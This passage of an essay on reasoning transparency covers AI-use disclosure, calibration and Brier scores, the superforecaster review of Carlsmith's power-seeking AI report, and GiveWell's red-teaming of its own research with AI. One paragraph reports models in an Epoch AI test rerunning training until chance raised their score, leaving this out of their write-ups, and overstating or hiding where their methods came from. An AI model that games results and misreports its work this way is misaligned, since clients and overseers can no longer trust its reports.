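### Training and ratings elsewhere

Effective Thesis' *Reasoning Transparency* (2023) adapts Muehlhauser's guidance for students and academics, and includes timed exercises. In one, a student takes about six minutes to summarise a paper in three to eight points. In another, the student spends five minutes listing the main claims of a section, with the confidence and support for each. The page also tells researchers to mention relevant work they knew about but left out. It says some of this may conflict with academic requirements, in which case students should follow it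 as closely as they can.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly and asks them to rate a paper's reasoning transparency. Its proposal to Coefficient Giving, *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, mentions these ratings as part of a plan to compare human and AI evaluators. The ratings might eventually show whether experts agree on which papers are transparent, but they wouldn't by themselves show whether those papers lead to better decisions.

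### Text written with AI

Muehlhauser wrote his list of kinds of support before AI models could write a plausible report. In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, Fairless (2026) argued that authors should now say how they used AI, because AI makes it very easy to produce research that merely looks sound. A reader objected that this was like asking which word processor someone had used, since the author remains responsible for every claim. Fairless replied that a reader given 80 pages of calculations would want to know if they were done on a calculator that makes random errors, even though the author should have checked them all.

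Many researchers now disclose their use of AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share was up from 4% in April 2026. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) estimates that between 25% and 50% of working papers contained AI writing by the summer. One economics journal now requires authors to declare their use of AI. Its model statement names the tool, gives the reason for using it and accepts full responsibility for the content.

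The Effective Altruism Forum began requiring people to disclose AI use on 7 May and replaced the rule on 3 July with automatic labels from a program that detects AI writing (Tremlett and Francis, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, 2026). Some people had been adding unnecessary disclosures, and others had posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially. Posts now get anything from no label to "~Entirely AI Written".

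An AI-text detector is harder to evade than a disclosure rule, but it doesn't check whether the claims in a commissioned report are well supported. As one commenter pointed out, somebody can accept an AI model's mistaken research and write it up in their own words. The text would carry no label, even though its claims would be no better supported.

A more useful model is the statement at the top of Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026). He says he wrote all the text himself and used AI to find examples, search for legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography. A client would also want to know whether a person had opened the sources.

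Readers have good reason to ask what each claim rests on. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new method for training AI. Neither came close to the human-made method used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also overstated how original their methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, but did not mention this.

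Owen and Bye note that the write-ups of the first two models weren't directly untrue. The problem was their omissions, which were mostly things Muehlhauser tells authors to include: how they did the research, what shortcuts they took and where the ideas came from. A model can produce 125 endnotes very quickly, so a long list is weaker evidence of care than it was in 2017, and the client will have to check some of them.

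## Putting numbers on confidence and getting outside review

Muehlhauser wants numerical probabilities for many of a report's claims because a grantmaker can check every endnote and still not know how sure the author is. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) lists the reasons he gave his colleagues for using them inside Open Philanthropy. If a grant investigator writes that a grantee will "likely" hit a milestone, a colleague can't tell whether that means 55% or 90%. Staff can also later check a numerical prediction against what happened, which is useful when a grant's effects are hard to measure.

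In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a test of how ordinary readers in 24 countries interpreted sentences from UN climate reports. The reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but readers took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the definitions allow. They did better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

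The probabilities can come from the authors, experts or paid forecasters. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the site Metaculus and had a rival site, Hypermind, run the same questions (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). For authors who supply the numbers themselves, Muehlhauser suggests training courses from a firm called Hubbard or from Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). He thinks training in statistics and in the report's subject is also important but takes longer.

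### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose two forecasters each predict whether twenty bills will pass, and ten do. The first gives every bill a 50% chance. The second gives a 90% chance to ten bills, nine of which pass, and a 10% chance to the other ten, one of which passes. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches the results, but only the second helps a funder choose which campaigns to support. Forecasters call this ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones resolution.

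The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. It is the average squared difference between each probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The first forecaster is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.1 eighteen times and by 0.9 twice, which gives (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.09.

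By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and had marked 743 true or false. Prieto calculated an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of the predicted events happened, and someone who always answered 50% would have scored about 0.25. The staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that events they rated above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. Those eight predictions are weak evidence by themselves, but the errors in several other ranges also leaned towards overconfidence.

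Resolution was the weaker part, at 0.037 on a scale where 0.25 is the best possible. Muehlhauser guessed that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, whereas resolution takes research, and staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. The same person usually wrote and later scored each prediction, which may have made the results look better than they were.

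If Muehlhauser is right, an author who adds 200 quick probabilities to a report is mostly telling the client how confident the author feels. That is useful, but the few numbers the recommendation depends on, such as the 40% chance of an early lead paint ban, are probably worth several hours each.

### What training adds

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to a forecasting course or no course, then scored both groups on geopolitical questions. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years. An improvement of 10% would lower a score of 0.21 to about 0.19.

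That is a good result for an hour, and it supports Muehlhauser's willingness to pay. Still, the volunteers answered questions that someone else had worded and that would soon have clear answers. Someone writing a commissioned report also has to decide which claims to put numbers on, and may not learn for decades whether those claims were right.

### The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

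As a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith wrote a report estimating the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes cause an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He broke his argument into six premises and put a probability on each, which made the report an unusually clear test of paid forecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review the report, make their own predictions on the same premises and answer some further questions about advanced AI.

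Each premise below assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
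| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. But across all the premises, his product is about 25 times theirs. The fifth premise contributes most to this reversal, since he gave it 40% and they gave it 5%. With his figure for that premise and their own for the rest, their product would have been 1.7%. So they largely agreed that dangerous AI was coming and would be hard to make safe, but expected people to stop it before it took over.

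When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the probability of all the premises together, they said 1%, about five times the product of their figures for the separate premises. One reason is that each figure is a median, and the product of the medians need not equal the median for the premises together. Suppose three people judge two premises, and one gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But two of the three people think the chance of both is 9%, so the median for both is 9%.

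An individual's numbers may not fit together either. One superforecaster gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 0.007%, but put the whole chain at 5%. Some critics think long chains of premises generally have this problem, because forecasters may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones, or may avoid very high probabilities, which makes the product too low. But the gap went the other way in the first round, in September 2022, when 21 superforecasters worked alone. Their median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.9%, while their median for the whole chain was 0.3%. A client who commissions a forecast like this should ask for both figures and have the forecasters explain any large difference.

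Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. He had found few persuasive arguments in the written reviews, and he was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already known that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He considered the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives nobody special authority. He did accept that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him somewhat less so.

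These are fair reasons, though an author could use most of them against any unwelcome review. The client still benefited, because it could see that it should investigate the fifth premise next. But finding this out was expensive, and a funder considering the $600,000 lead paint campaign could not sensibly spend $231,000 checking the report.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

It is hard to tell from past predictions whether Carlsmith is right to doubt long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old predictions made at least ten years ahead and found many too vague to score.

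Shorter-term forecasts about AI have a poor record so far. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Of these, four were about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

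Across all the short-run questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The institute found no significant relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

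This record does not show that Carlsmith was right, because none of the 38 questions tested whether people would keep control of advanced AI, which is where he and the superforecasters who reviewed his report disagreed. The superforecasters already thought advanced AI more likely than he did. Their figures are best read as what careful people thought in 2022 and 2023, when they gave a 12% chance that AI matching people in all areas would exist by 2043.

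### Probabilities from AI forecasters

A client in 2026 can also buy probabilities from AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its test. An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) found them close to that level.

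Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputed the July result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores came from 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are merely copying prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts had almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

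Metaculus has more recent human scores. Its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. In results from 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

The price difference is large. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the makers of the best AI forecasters in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, 200 probabilities would cost $280.

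But a report may most need conditional probabilities, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. Five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional, and so is the estimate of what happens if a funder pays for a campaign. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought it had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. Alexander adds that both people and AI keep underestimating progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it did.

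### Reviewers who disagree

Forecasters mainly test a report's numbers, while outside reviewers can also criticise its reasoning. Muehlhauser wants reviewers to see a nearly final version, presumably so that they don't review arguments the author is about to drop. But a serious objection then arrives after most of the budget has been spent, so the author and client should set aside some time and money for revisions. Muehlhauser says the author also needs money to pay reviewers and enough time to find suitable ones.

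He also suggests choosing reviewers with opposing views. The reviews of Carlsmith's report show why. Twelve other people reviewed it, and most of them gave probabilities for his premises. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk of catastrophe at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of MIRI put it above 77%. Much of the difference came from the third premise, about how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power. Thorstad gave it 0.1%, and Soares gave a slightly different version 95%. If Carlsmith had asked only one of them, Open Philanthropy might have concluded that experts found his 5% estimate far too high or far too low.

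### GiveWell's checks on its own work

In 2023 GiveWell red teamed its own research on the four charities it rates highest, deliberately searching for ways the research could be wrong. This was easier to arrange than outside review, and it turned up 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that, in 2024, the exercise led to about $37 million in grants GiveWell would not otherwise have made and prevented about $20 million in grants it would otherwise have made. Its grants in the period totaled about $340 million.

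Most of the change came from GiveWell's mistake of often relying on a single source for its figures on deaths and disease. When it compared several sources, it concluded that its usual one had badly understated malaria in Chad, and it directed over $29 million in new funding there. Endnotes alone would not have revealed the problem, because the figure was properly cited to a respectable source.

Another mistake did not change any grants. GiveWell had assumed that only 5% to 10% of young children would have bed nets without its campaigns, and it now thinks 25% to 30% would use nets from elsewhere. The correction lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but they still looked good enough to fund.

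The dollar figures are GiveWell's own rough estimates, and they show that decisions changed, not necessarily that they improved. One of the 4 mistakes was a failure to talk to outside experts. Staff spent 60 days at conferences and on site visits in 2023 and 240 in 2024, and GiveWell thinks the extra contact helped it avoid about $4 million in grants. Internal reviewers can catch many mistakes, but they may miss the same things the writers missed.

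### AI as a critic

GiveWell does not have enough staff to examine every programme this closely, so it tried using AI between May and September 2025. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the method. One AI summarised the academic literature on a programme in 15 to 20 pages. Another read this summary alongside GiveWell's own research, listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms, checked whether the research already covered them and picked the best 15. Staff then read the results, and the whole process took about 75 minutes of their time per report.

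Staff judged about 15% of the criticisms useful. By December 2025, they had the informal impression that newer models had raised this to around 30%. The AI often invented details, including focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, and it attached numbers with no real basis to its criticisms. Staff picked out 17 points to look into across the six programmes. They already knew about 11 of these but had left them out of the material they gave the AI.

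One of the six new points was that GiveWell might be overestimating the benefits of treating malnourished children. Programmes weigh children when they are at their worst and again when they have improved, and some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The AI was most useful on syphilis, where GiveWell had read less of the research, and added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had studied for years.

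A reader asked whether the AI had just repeated criticisms that GiveWell had published elsewhere. GiveWell replied that even the points its staff already knew had not appeared in its public writing on those topics. Another question was whether staff would have learned more by spending the 75 minutes reading research themselves. GiveWell had not tested this rigorously, but its impression was that the AI was worth the time only on subjects staff had studied less.

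An outside developer then argued that GiveWell had given one AI too much to do. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, he describes dividing the work among several AI agents. Some investigated one narrow question each, another checked every source, and another tested how each criticism affected GiveWell's spreadsheet. A final pair debated the remaining criticisms. He tried this on GiveWell's water chlorination research for about $30. Of 31 criticisms, 28 survived, and he reported no invented evidence.

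That is about 90%, but it can't be compared directly with GiveWell's 15% to 30%. GiveWell counted what its researchers found useful, whereas the developer counted what passed his own AI checks, which he admits may have been too lenient. He also used a different company's model, so the set-up may not explain all of the improvement. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own system with several agents, most of them acting as different kinds of critic, and that this system worked better than its published method.
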